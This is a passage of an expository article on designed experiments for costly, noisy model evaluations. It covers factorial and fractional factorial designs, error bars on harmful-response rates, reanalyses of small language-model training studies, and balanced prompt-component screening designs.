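# Sensitivity Analysis with Small Designed Experiments for Costly and Noisy Model Evaluations

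## Many settings, few runs and noisy results

Sensitivity analysis studies how much a system's output changes when its inputs change. Engineers apply it to physical processes and computer simulations. Machine-learning researchers apply it to trained models, whose behaviour depends on training choices, prompts, filters and the procedure that scores the answers. When every measurement is expensive, experimenters can't try all the combinations, so they have to choose a small set of measurements in advance. Design of experiments is the branch of statistics that deals with this choice. Much of it developed in agriculture and manufacturing, where one measurement could take a season or tie up a production line. It carries over fairly directly to language models, since a training run followed by a safety test is also slow and expensive, and its results vary a little each time.

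Some settings that matter look trivial. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran the same automated attack against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under several implementations that a researcher might reasonably choose. The attack succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time, depending on the chat template, the filter on the attack's text and the model's numerical precision, but only 47% of the time without a system message.

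### Five switches and 32 runs

Suppose a team preparing a language model for release must choose five on/off settings: extra safety training, a system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests, a filter on incoming requests, a filter on outgoing answers, and web search. To test a version of the system, the team sends it 400 prompts, and a judge (another language model) marks which answers are harmful. The team has money for 32 tests.

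Each setting is a *factor*, and off and on are its two *levels*. A *run* is one execution of the whole procedure at one combination of levels. A *replicate* repeats a run at the same levels with fresh randomness. For the safety-training factor, this means training the model again as well as testing it again. The measured share of harmful answers is the *response*. Five factors at two levels have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so the budget covers every combination once, with no replicates. The same budget would also cover sixteen combinations twice, which is the plan in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of five changes to small language models.

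In this example, we vary two of the five factors and hold the other three fixed. The rates below are invented and, for now, contain no noise.

| | System prompt off | System prompt on |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training off | 30% | 29% |
| Safety training on | 8% | 3% |

The *main effect* of a factor is the average response at its high level minus the average response at its low level, with both averages taken over the other factors. The average rate is 29.5% without safety training and 5.5% with it, so the main effect of safety training is −24 percentage points. The system prompt changes the average from 19% to 16%, a main effect of −3 points.

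The system prompt lowers the rate by 1 point without safety training and by 5 points with it, so the average effect of −3 points describes neither row of the table. An *interaction* is the extent to which one factor's effect depends on the level of another. The textbook chapter *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* follows the usual convention of halving the difference between the two conditional effects, which here gives (−5 − (−1))/2 = −2 points. If the interaction were zero, the prompt would have the same effect in both rows, and the team could add the separate effects to predict any combination.

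Real improvements often don't add up this way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports how much computation each of several training improvements saves when tested alone. Multiplying these savings predicts a 21.7-fold gain over an older type of network, but together the improvements gave only 7.9-fold because they overlapped. The opposite can also happen. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) points out that if two components help only in combination, a test that adds or removes one at a time shows no effect from either.

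### Ranking the factors and finding where to operate

The team might want to use its 32 runs to rank the factors, so that it can concentrate on the few that matter. *Process Improvement*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this *screening* and suggests narrowing the list to between two and five factors. Or the team might want to find an *operating region*, a range of settings within which the harmful-response rate stays acceptable, preferably one where small changes in the settings have little effect on the rate. For this, NIST recommends fitting a model of the response over the settings and searching the fitted surface for the target response or a flat area.

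A good answer to one of these questions can be a bad answer to the other. In the table, the system prompt ranks far below safety training, and a team that kept only the top factor would end up at 8%. If the limit for release is 5%, no version without safety training comes close, and among the versions with it, the system prompt determines whether the model passes. Numerical settings can behave the same way. A learning rate may rank first because it ruins training over most of its range, yet hardly matter within the narrow band where training works.

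This is close to the distinction between *global* sensitivity, which concerns the whole space of possible inputs, and *local* sensitivity, which concerns one point in it. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, concentrate on global sensitivity and find that even there the ranking of factors depends on how importance is measured. A team that asks which factor matters most therefore has to specify the measure. In their simulation of material strength, which had ten inputs, input 6 always ranked first. Input 3 ranked second when they measured importance by the share of the output's variance, but input 7 ranked second when they measured it by the change in the output's whole distribution.

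The limited number of runs narrows the options further. Francom and Nachtsheim often use a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that quickly predicts the response at untried settings. For the type they favour when data are scarce, they have in mind roughly 10 to 100 runs per input. With five factors, that means at least 50 runs, and the team has 32. Francom and Nachtsheim's simulation also returned the same output every time for the same inputs, but a safety test does not.

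### How noisy a harmful-response rate is

Say the true rate for some combination is 10%. Each prompt contributes a 1 if the answer is harmful and a 0 if it is not, and a variable of that kind has variance p(1 − p), here 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Averaging over n independent prompts divides the variance by n. The *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is the square root of the result:

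√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.09/400) = 0.015

So the team's figure is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points, and about 95% of such tests would give a figure between 7% and 13%. Halving this standard error takes four times as many prompts, or 1,600. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. Few safety papers do, according to Beyer and colleagues, although the usual datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. In their example, an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, and the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

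The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but test sets frequently contain families of related items, such as several questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error was about three times as large once he allowed for the grouping. A set of jailbreak prompts that presents each forbidden request in ten disguises probably has the same problem, and 400 such prompts may carry little more information than 40 independent ones.

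A comparison between two settings improves a good deal, at no cost, if both face the same prompts. Suppose version A gives 48 harmful answers out of 400 and version B gives 32, a difference of 4 points. With a separate set of prompts for each version, the standard error of that difference is 2.1 points, and the result is a little short of the conventional threshold of two standard errors. Now let the prompts be the same, and suppose that 28 of them drew harmful answers from both versions. Only 24 prompts separate the two, 20 of them against A and 4 against B, and the standard error falls to 1.2 points. The reason is that some prompts are hard for every version. Their difficulty moves both scores in the same direction, and subtraction removes it. In symbols, where A and B are the scores on a single prompt and the bars mark averages over all n prompts:

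Var(Ā − B̄) = (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B))/n

Pairing helps more when the covariance between the two versions' scores is larger. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that, for pairs of models on a programming test of 164 questions, the standard error of the difference is typically about 6 points without pairing, 4 points with it, and 1 to 2 points when the tester also averages over several answers to each question. The data come entirely from tests with right and wrong answers, so it is unclear how much these methods would reduce the standard error for harmful-response rates, though they should still reduce it.

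Using the same prompts in every run makes comparisons more precise, but it doesn't make the prompts more representative. NIST's report AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the items in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of items behind it). The same 32 runs can give a precise estimate of benchmark accuracy but only a vague one of generalized accuracy.

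Results also vary for reasons other than the choice of prompts. The model samples its answers at random, so it can refuse a prompt on one run and comply with it on another. Safety training depends on a random seed, and the choice of judge affects which answers are marked as harmful. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that in his safety and ideology applications the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that allowed for such choices in the scoring pipeline.

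### Changing one factor at a time or all of them together

Ronald Fisher, the statistician at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England, thought it was wrong to vary one factor at a time, which is the obvious way to study five settings. In 1926 he argued that nature responds best to "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire", and that a single question often gets no useful answer until the experimenter has raised another topic. He favoured experiments that combine every level of each factor with every level of the others. John Bennet Lawes and Joseph Henry Gilbert had run such trials at Rothamsted in the nineteenth century. Fisher supplied the argument for them and used the name *factorial* in *The Design of Experiments* (1935). His colleague Frank Yates worked out much of the analysis.

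A later case from the bearing manufacturer SKF shows a combined effect that the older habit can miss. Engineers there planned eight runs to test a cheaper cage, the part that holds the balls in place. The statistician Christer Hellstrand showed them how to vary two more factors in the same eight runs. The cage hardly affected bearing life. Changing the heat treatment alone raised it from 18 to 21 units, and changing the shape of the outer ring alone raised it to 23, but changing both raised it to 106.

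Fisher's argument also concerns precision. Let s be the standard deviation of the response between replicates, from all causes, and let N be the total number of runs. Assume that s is the same at every combination and that errors in different runs are independent.

In a balanced two-level design, every factor is on in half of the runs and off in the other half, and the levels of the other factors are spread evenly over both halves. A main effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 runs each. Each average has variance s²/(N/2) = 2s²/N, and the variances of independent quantities add, so the main effect has variance

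2s²/N + 2s²/N = 4s²/N

All N runs go into this estimate, and the same N runs, regrouped, go into the estimate for every other factor.

One-at-a-time testing of k factors needs k + 1 configurations: a baseline with everything off, and k versions with a single factor on. With equal repeats, each configuration gets N/(k + 1) runs. An effect is the difference between one version's average and the baseline's, and its variance is

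s²(k + 1)/N + s²(k + 1)/N = 2(k + 1)s²/N

With five factors, one-at-a-time testing estimates each effect with variance 12s²/N, three times the variance of the balanced design, because each estimate uses only two of the six groups of runs. The balanced design reaches a variance of s²/8 with 32 runs, while one-at-a-time testing needs 96. For k factors the ratio of the variances is (k + 1)/2, so with ten factors it would be 5.5.

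When s is 1.5 points, the standard error of each main effect is 0.53 points in the team's balanced design. It is 0.95 points in one-at-a-time testing with five repeats of each configuration, which takes 30 runs in all. If a factor truly lowers the harmful-response rate by 1.5 points, that effect is nearly three standard errors from zero in the balanced design and about one and a half in one-at-a-time testing.

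The comparison is slightly unfair to one-at-a-time testing, because every effect uses the baseline and a sensible experimenter would repeat it more often. The best split gives the baseline √k times as many runs as each other configuration, which reduces the runs needed for five factors from 96 to about 84. The assumption that s is constant is also rough, since with 400 prompts the standard error is 2.3 points at a true rate of 30% and 0.9 points at 3%.

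The value of s is also not known in advance. Shared prompts make it smaller when comparing settings, while training seeds and judges make it larger. Replicates are the direct way to estimate it. *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* works through an experiment by Alessio Bucciarelli and colleagues on extracting a protein from silk, with sixteen combinations of four factors and three replicates of each. The spread within the triples gave s² = 6.76. With N = 48, each effect has a variance of 4s²/N and so a standard error of 0.75 percentage points of weight loss, which is small compared with the effects of temperature (10.8 points) and salt concentration (11.5 points).

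The two approaches also estimate different things when factors interact. Starting from the version with everything off, the team would find that the system prompt lowers the rate by 1 point and safety training lowers it by 22. Adding these effects predicts a rate of 7% with both, but the true rate is 3%, and a team with a limit of 5% might drop the prompt as useless. On the other hand, if web search is certain to stay off, the team needs the filter's effect with web search off, not an average over both cases.

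One-at-a-time testing is reasonable when the noise is small compared with the effects, the effects are roughly additive, and the only goal is to improve the system. If noise is small, one run per configuration is enough, and six runs can replace 32. If effects are additive, a factor has the same effect everywhere as it does at the baseline. Someone who only wants improvement can keep each change that helps, test the next one on top of it, and stop when the result is good enough, without estimating how much each change contributed. The attack experiment by Beyer and colleagues changed one factor at a time, comparing a reference setup with five variants that each differed from it in one respect. This was enough to show that such details matter, since one of them moved the success rate by 30 points, but it can't show how an attack would fare under two of the changes at once.

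Safety settings will often violate at least one of the three conditions. Harmful-response rates are noisy, and several safeguards aimed at the same requests are unlikely to have additive effects, since a second filter cannot block what the first has already blocked. Optimising each factor individually can also miss better settings. NIST notes that many industrial processes have run at sub-optimal settings for years despite this tuning.

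When all factors are varied together, the number of combinations doubles with each new factor, so six factors have 64 combinations and ten have 1,024. Experimenters therefore run a balanced fraction of them. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, for example, runs eight of the sixteen combinations for its four components. Running only a fraction causes some *aliasing*, in which two effects rise and fall together across the chosen runs and the data cannot separate them.

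## Five training choices tested in sixteen combinations

With five on/off switches, a well-chosen half of the 32 combinations is enough to estimate every main effect and two-way interaction, assuming that interactions among three or more switches are negligible. Finney introduced experiments of this kind, called *fractional factorial designs*, in *The fractional replication of factorial arrangements*. Statisticians usually cite the paper as 1945, though Rothamsted's catalogue dates it 1943.

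Two studies from 2026 used such a half to find out which choices matter when training a small language model. Biswa Sengupta of JPMorgan Chase wrote the first, *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* Developers measure their improvements against different baselines, so it is hard to know which ones still help when combined. Sengupta made five of them into switches on one eight-layer model with 51 million parameters:

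- G adds a gate, a learned filter on the output of each attention layer (the part that lets a word draw on earlier words), and narrows other layers to pay for it.
- M replaces AdamW, the usual algorithm for updating the weights, with a newer one called Muon.
- S adds steps that normalise the signals inside the network.
- E gives seven of the layers 32 small "expert" networks each. Every token (a word or piece of a word) uses three of them, plus one that is always active.
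- H replaces six of the eight attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, which keeps earlier text in a memory of fixed size.

The response is the loss on about 10 million held-out tokens. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A fall of 0.1 nats means that p is typically about 10% higher.

### Choosing the half

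Each letter stands for its switch's column of signs, where −1 means off and +1 means on. The half contains all sixteen combinations of G, M, S and E, with H set to the product of those four.

| Switches on | G | M | S | E | H = GMSE | GM | SEH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | − | − | − | − | + | + | + |
| G | + | − | − | − | − | − | − |
| M | − | + | − | − | − | − | − |
| G, M, H | + | + | − | − | + | + | + |
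| S | − | − | + | − | − | + | + |
| G, S, H | + | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| M, S, H | − | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| G, M, S | + | + | + | − | − | + | + |
| E | − | − | − | + | − | + | + |
| G, E, H | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| M, E, H | − | + | − | + | + | − | − |
| G, M, E | + | + | − | + | − | + | + |
| S, E, H | − | − | + | + | + | + | + |
| G, S, E | + | − | + | + | − | − | − |
| M, S, E | − | + | + | + | − | − | − |
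| all five | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |

The product of all five switches is +1 in every row, so each row has an even number of minus signs and one, three or five switches on. The all-off baseline has five minus signs and a product of −1, so it falls in the other half, along with the ten pairs and the five combinations of four switches. Sengupta used a separate baseline run to see what a switch does on its own.

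Statisticians write I for a column that contains only +1s, so the rule for this half is

I = GMSEH

This rule is the *defining relation*, and all the aliases follow from it. Any column multiplied by itself gives I. Multiplying both sides by G therefore cancels the G on the right, and multiplying by GM cancels both letters:

G = MSEH

GM = SEH

The last two columns of the table confirm the second line, since GM and SEH have the same sign in all sixteen rows. Any calculation with the GM column therefore gives the sum of the two effects. The textbook chapter *Fractional factorial designs* explains that one can estimate either effect only by assuming that the other is zero. More replicates would make the estimate of the sum more precise but wouldn't separate the two effects.

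A design's *resolution* is the number of letters in the shortest word of its defining relation. This design has resolution five, written V, so each main effect is aliased with a four-way interaction and each two-way interaction with a three-way one. No two-way interaction is aliased with another. With four factors, the longest possible word is ABCD, which gives AB = CD, so two-way interactions are aliased with each other. *Recent developments in the design of field experiments* (1946) describes fractions as being of little use for fewer than five factors because of such aliases.

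### What the 32 training runs showed

Sengupta trained each of the sixteen combinations with two seeds. The table gives the average loss where a column is +1 minus the average loss where it is −1, with the alias after the slash. It includes all five main effects and the six interactions that can be distinguished from the noise.

| Effect / alias | Mean | Seed 0 | Seed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E / GMSH | −0.0983 | −0.0964 | −0.1001 |
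| M / GSEH | −0.0506 | −0.0486 | −0.0526 |
| H / GMSE | −0.0365 | −0.0369 | −0.0361 |
| S / GMEH | −0.0194 | −0.0190 | −0.0198 |
| G / MSEH | +0.0018 | +0.0021 | +0.0015 |
| MH / GSE | +0.0122 | +0.0106 | +0.0139 |
| GM / SEH | +0.0116 | +0.0108 | +0.0124 |
| SE / GMH | −0.0111 | −0.0124 | −0.0099 |
| ME / GSH | −0.0092 | −0.0094 | −0.0090 |
| GE / MSH | −0.0068 | −0.0073 | −0.0063 |
| GS / MEH | −0.0052 | −0.0063 | −0.0041 |

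Repeated runs of the same combination differed with a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats. The variance of each effect is 4s²/N, so with N = 32 the standard error is 0.0013. Sengupta adjusted for fifteen simultaneous comparisons and got a margin of ±0.0043. Four of the main effects are well outside this margin, and the gate's effect is within it. With one seed and no replicates, the usual substitute for a noise estimate was about six times too high to be accurate, and the effect of S would have gone undetected.

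Experts have the largest effect, lowering the loss by 0.098 nats, but they also triple the model's total parameters to 161 million, even though each token uses about as many as before. Some of the gain may come from the extra capacity. M changes the learning rate as well as the optimizer, because Muon came with its own learning rate.

An interaction is half the difference between two conditional effects. If GSE is negligible, Muon therefore lowers the loss by 0.0506 + 0.0122 = 0.063 nats without Gated DeltaNet and by 0.038 nats with it, so the effects of the two changes partly overlap. Extra normalisation, by contrast, lowers the loss more when experts are present (0.031 nats) than when they are absent (0.008 nats).

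These interactions were similar under a second seed, which draws new starting weights, with a correlation of 0.94 between the seeds, so they are probably not accidents of the starting weights. Sengupta also checked that runs with the same seed received the same batches of text, but such runs can still start from different weights. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) compared two architectures with the same seed and found that 53 of 140 shared blocks of weights started from different values, because the two programs drew their random numbers in a different order. Once the researchers copied the weights across, an apparent interaction of −0.69 became +0.07, with an interval that included zero.

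A software fault can also look like an interaction in the results if it affects only some combinations. During development, Sengupta found that one normalisation routine let the model use information from the next token, but only at a particular layer width. Sengupta repaired the fault before the final runs.

### Whether the gains add up

Sengupta finds that the effects of the five choices mostly add up. The largest interaction is 0.012 nats, or about 0.017 with the margin added, which is below the 0.02 that the study treats as practically important. The gains from experts and Muon are several times as large.

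The baseline run suggests that this answer is too generous. If only main effects and two-way interactions exist, the effect of G with everything else off is G − (GM + GS + GE + GH). At seed 0 the terms in parentheses sum to +0.0014, so G alone should change the loss by 0.0021 − 0.0014 = +0.0007. It actually lowered the loss by 0.019. The prediction and the measurement differ by 0.020 nats, and this difference is about four times its standard error of 0.005.

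The two-way model has as many coefficients as there are trained combinations, so it reproduces all sixteen exactly. The error must therefore be in its prediction for the baseline, which was 0.020 nats worse than predicted. This means each switch alone improves on the baseline by more than the model predicts. After this correction, the five separate gains add up to about 0.29 nats, while all five switches together beat the baseline by about 0.22.

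So a developer who added up gains measured one at a time would get roughly three quarters of the total they expected. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found a similar shortfall, with a combined gain about two thirds of the predicted one on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied savings become sums. The two studies disagree less than it seems from their summaries, because Sengupta's main effects are averages over models that already have some of the other changes, and so include much of the overlap. The three-quarters figure rests on a single baseline run, which would be worth repeating before relying on the figure.

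### Are high-order interactions small?

The half fraction does not separate out sixteen high-order effects (ten three-way, five four-way and one five-way). The baseline error of 0.020 is their sum, with a plus or minus sign on each. None of them has to be large, because sixteen effects of about 0.005 each would typically produce a sum that size if the signs are random. Effects of 0.005 hardly matter for E, M or H, but they are as large as the smallest interactions in the table.

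Evidence from other fields suggests that high-order interactions are uncommon but not rare enough to ignore. *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006) reanalysed 113 responses from 46 published experiments, mostly in engineering, that had run every combination of their factors. It found that 41% of main effects were large enough to stand out, compared with 11% of two-way interactions, 6.8% of three-way and 2.8% of four-way. At those rates, and treating effects as independent, an experiment with five factors has a better than even chance of containing at least one sizeable three-way or four-way interaction. Li thinks the rates may be too high, because people tend to run every combination only after discarding the unimportant factors. But Li judged effects by the same method that overestimated the noise in Sengupta's study, so the analysis may have missed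 small real effects.

Li also found that interactions mostly occur among factors that have sizeable main effects. A two-way interaction stood out in 4.5% of cases when only one of its factors had such an effect, and a three-way interaction stood out in 15% of cases when all three did. By these rates, the odds are about three to one that the contrast labelled GM is really its alias SEH, because G has no clear main effect and S, E and H all do. But reading that contrast as SEH increases the error of 0.020 for the baseline run. Reading GS and GE as their aliases MEH and MSH would remove about two thirds of that error. I don't think the existing runs are enough to determine which labels are right.

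The assumption can fail much more badly when effects multiply. Suppose five independent filters each let through 10% of the harmful requests that reach them, and every request succeeds when no filter is on. Over all 32 combinations, the main effect of one filter is −8.2 percentage points. The 16 combinations with an odd number of filters on give an estimate of −3.7 points, because the four-way interaction aliased with the main effect cancels more than half of it. If each filter let through 50% instead, the estimate would be close enough, at −15.2 points against a true −15.8. This design is therefore poorly suited to testing strong safeguards when the response is a raw rate.

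Logarithms turn products into sums, so analysing the logarithm of the rate removes the problem in this example. But a test with 400 prompts will often find no harmful answers when several strong filters are on, and zero has no logarithm. The transformation can also complicate the analysis. In one of Li's examples, an experiment on clutches, it raised the number of sizeable two-way interactions from nine to twelve.

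### Extra runs that separate aliases

The complete remedy is to run the other half. In that half, the product of the five columns is −1, so GM = −SEH, and the same calculation gives GM − SEH. Suppose the second half gave +0.0100 where the first gave +0.0116. The average of the two, 0.0108, would be GM, and half the difference, 0.0008, would be SEH. Stat-Ease, which makes software for designed experiments, calls adding such a fraction a *foldover*. Sengupta would need to run sixteen more combinations with two seeds each, or 32 more training runs.

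Checking one doubtful interaction takes far fewer models. GM can be checked by comparing four models with S, E and H off: the baseline, G alone, M alone, and G with M. The interaction is G's effect with M on minus its effect with M off, divided by two. SEH can't affect this estimate because S, E and H stay off. G alone and M alone are already among the sixteen combinations, so only the baseline and G with M are new. With two seeds per model, the standard error is about 0.0025 nats, small enough to distinguish 0.0116 from zero. The estimate can still include three-way interactions that contain both G and M, so it checks whether GM is the right label but doesn't measure the average interaction exactly.

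Sometimes the useful extra run is the combination that someone intends to use. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* tested half of the possible combinations, estimated from the main effects that the best one was outside that half, and added it as a ninth run.

### The same design on a clock

The second study asks which settings to avoid when each training run gets only a few minutes. Chavarro Polania (2026), in *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, varied five factors on a small language model:

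- the number of layers (6 or 8)
- the width of the model relative to its depth (48 or 72)
- the learning rate for the weight matrices (0.03 or 0.05)
- the batch size, the amount of text behind each update of the weights (262,144 or 524,288 tokens)
- the share of training over which the learning rate declines (25% or 50%)

The design is again a resolution V half fraction. After a pilot with one seed, Chavarro Polania ran all sixteen combinations with five seeds at each of two budgets, 5 and 10 minutes, for a total of 160 runs. The response is the number of bits the model uses per byte of held-out text. Lower is better, so a positive effect means the higher level is worse.

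| Factor | 2 minutes (one seed) | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | +0.1847 | +0.0818 | +0.0346 |
| Depth | +0.1112 | +0.0568 | +0.0180 |
| Relative width | +0.1109 | +0.0441 | +0.0059 |
| Learning rate | −0.0597 | −0.0165 | −0.0045 |
| Length of decline | +0.0448 | +0.0054 | −0.0013 |

Testing five effects makes at least one false finding more likely than testing a single effect. Chavarro Polania therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which aims to keep the expected share of false findings below a chosen level, here 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 in turn. The largest p-value below its threshold counts as a finding, and so do all the smaller ones. Batch size, depth, width and learning rate passed at both budgets, while the length of the decline failed at both. Learning rate had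 the weakest evidence of the four that passed. Its p-value at 10 minutes was 0.022, which is below its threshold of 0.04 but would fail a stricter rule that uses 0.01 for every effect.

The ranking held when the budget doubled from 5 to 10 minutes, but the effects shrank unevenly. The penalty fell by 58% for batch size and 87% for width. At 10 minutes, the intervals for width and learning rate overlap almost completely, so their order is uncertain. The analysis also assumed the same noise level for every combination, but at 5 minutes the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.003 for the second-best combination and 0.05 for the worst.

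Chavarro Polania then fixed the batch size at its lower level and ran all sixteen combinations of the other four factors, twice at each budget. No effects are aliased within this smaller experiment. The largest interaction was between depth and width, at +0.0101 after 5 minutes and +0.0049 after 10. Chavarro Polania concludes that interactions are real but smaller than the main penalties.

I think this conclusion is too strong, because the follow-up fixed batch size, the factor whose interactions look largest. The 5-minute penalty for depth was 0.023 in the follow-up, which used only small batches, and 0.057 in the screen, which averaged over both batch sizes. If both figures are right, the penalty with large batches would be about 0.091, and the interaction between depth and batch size would be 0.034, three times the largest one in the follow-up. The comparison is rough because the follow-up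 used a single fixed seed. Fitting interactions to the 160 seeded runs could check it directly, but Chavarro Polania fitted only main effects.

Random search did about as well as the screen at finding a good combination. Chavarro Polania drew five sets of sixteen random combinations at 10 minutes, and in three of them the best run matched or beat the pilot's best. All five winners had six layers and the smaller batch size. The screen is useful because it measures the effects of these two settings, while a list of winners only suggests that they are responsible.

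### From small models to larger ones

A ranking that is stable between 5 and 10 minutes can still be wrong for an hour-long run. At an intermediate width of 64, eight layers were worse than six by 0.117 after 2 minutes and by 0.019 after 5, and no different after 10. After an hour, an eight-layer model of that width reached 0.975 bits per byte, while the best combination from the screen, with six layers, reached 0.984. Fixing the depth at six after the screen would have meant missing the better model. The eight-layer model's extra parameters probably explain part of its advantage.

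The results also depended on hardware. Chavarro Polania compared four selected models on a second machine with a different graphics processor and operating system. The best combination from the screen came last on that machine at both 10 and 60 minutes, behind a control that had come last on the first machine. The eight-layer model stayed ahead on both machines in runs of up to 24 hours, though the longest runs had only two seeds per model.

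Both studies used models of roughly 50 million parameters, and Sengupta warns that the ranking of optimisers can change with model size, tuning and training budget. There is some evidence that combined gains carry over when a model doubles in size. *Apertus* (2025) tested changes one at a time on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, then combined the successful ones in a model with 3 billion. The combined version reached the same training loss with 30% to 40% fewer tokens, but a single combined run can't show whether every change still contributed.

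A developer applying Sengupta's results to a larger model could therefore treat them as a shortlist and repeat only the comparisons that affect the decision. The most obvious comparison is between the model with all five switches on and the one with only the gate off. The gate has almost no average effect, but removing it from the full set might still help or hurt. The model without the gate is in the half of the combinations that Sengupta didn't run, so this comparison is missing even at 51 million parameters.

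## Fifteen prompt components screened in twenty-one runs

A prompt for a language model often contains optional parts, such as a role for the model to play, a worked example or an instruction to check the answer. Each part is a factor with two levels, present or absent. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, tested which of fifteen such parts change how many school maths problems the model Llama 3.1 8B solves. The parts can be combined in 32,768 ways, and the budget was 21 runs.

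Xie and colleagues also put exactly three components in every prompt, because models follow instructions less reliably when a prompt contains many. This leaves 455 possible prompts and rules out the balanced designs that statisticians would normally use for so many factors.

### Eleven factors in twelve runs

In 1946 Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman, who worked at the British Ministry of Supply, published designs that estimate the main effects of up to N − 1 factors in N runs, where N is a multiple of four. This is their design for eleven factors:

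| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| 2 | − | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − |
| 3 | − | − | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + |
| 4 | + | − | − | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − |
| 5 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | + | + | − | − |
| 6 | − | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | + | + | − |
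| 7 | − | − | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | + | + |
| 8 | + | − | − | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | + |
| 9 | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| 10 | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | − | + | − |
| 11 | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | − | + |
| 12 | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | − |

Columns 1 and 2 show how the balance works. Both factors are on in runs 1, 9 and 10, and both are off in runs 3, 6 and 7. Factor 1 is on and factor 2 is off in runs 4, 8 and 12, and the reverse is true in runs 2, 5 and 11. Each combination occurs three times, so the effect of factor 2 cancels out of the estimate for factor 1. All 55 pairs of columns have this property.

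The design is so small because Plackett and Burman assumed that interactions are negligible. Multiplying column 1 by column 2 gives a column that agrees with column 3 in eight runs and disagrees in four. The estimate for factor 3 therefore includes (8 − 4)/12, or one third, of any interaction between factors 1 and 2. Because of this partial aliasing, an interaction of 6 points would shift the estimate for factor 3 by 2 points.

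### What a limit of three components does to the balance

In a balanced design, the average run has half the factors on. With fifteen components, that would be 7.5 per prompt, well above the limit of three.

With a limit of three components per prompt, 21 prompts have 63 places to fill, so the average component appears in 63/15 = 4.2 of them. This uneven split makes its effect harder to estimate. If s is the standard deviation between replicates, comparing 4.2 runs with the other 16.8 gives a variance of about 0.30s², while an even split of 21 runs would give 0.19s². The experiment provides very little information about interactions between components. Each prompt contains three pairs, so the 21 prompts cover at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs, and at least 42 pairs never appear together.

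Xie and colleagues gave up the even split and tried to make the counts equal instead. Let r be the number of prompts that contain a given component, and let m be the number that contain a given pair. The design should make this score as small as possible:

Φ = w₁ × average of (r − 4.2)² + w₂ × average of (m − 0.6)²

The first average covers the fifteen components and the second covers the 105 pairs. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each kind of imbalance counts. A smaller example has six components, A to F, in seven prompts of three:

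ABC, ADE, ADF, BDE, BEF, CDF, CEF

A, B and C each appear three times, and D, E and F four times. Every pair appears together once or twice. No design of this size can be more even, because 21 places don't divide equally among six components. A computer finds such designs by starting from random prompts, swapping a component that is in a prompt for one that is not whenever this lowers Φ, and stopping when no swap helps. It repeats this from several random starts and keeps the design with the lowest Φ.

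Xie and colleagues describe their tuned designs for the maths experiment as perfectly balanced in how often each component appears, but the designs can't be exactly balanced because 63 places don't divide equally among fifteen components. At best, twelve components appear four times and three appear five times.

Because every prompt contains three components, the 21 runs show how the components compare with each other, but not whether any of them is better than no component at all. If every component were one point more harmful, every prompt would score three points lower, and the results would look the same as if the model were three points worse at maths. A positive coefficient therefore means only that a component is better than the average of the fifteen.

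### The pilot, the tuning and the Lasso

The experimenter has to choose the weights in Φ before seeing the results. Xie and colleagues began with a pilot of sixteen prompts, one with no components and fifteen with a single component each. They tested each prompt on 50 problems, for 800 questions in total.

They then used the size of the pilot effects to simulate the main experiment. For a range of values of w₁, with w₂ fixed at 1, they built a design and generated artificial results in which three, four or five components had an effect. They ran the planned analysis on these results and scored it by how well it found the right components:

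F1 = 2 × correct selections/(number selected + number truly active)

F1 is 1 for a perfect selection and 0 if no selection is correct. Choosing the best w₁ for each of the three assumed numbers of active components gave three tuned designs.

The pilot is a weak basis for this tuning. The model is about 83% accurate without any components, and at that accuracy a score on 50 problems has a standard error of √(0.83 × 0.17/50), or 5.3 percentage points. Many of the pilot effects were probably noise, and ignoring their signs makes noisy effects look larger, on average, than they are.

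In the main experiment, Xie and colleagues tested every prompt on the same 200 problems, which removes much of the noise from comparisons between prompts. They ran the experiment separately for each tuned design and for several others, including an untuned design with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and a random one.

To pick out the components that matter, they used the *Lasso*, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that bring the predictions closest to the measured accuracies. It gives nearly every component a coefficient other than zero, even if the component does nothing. The Lasso adds a penalty for the size of the coefficients:

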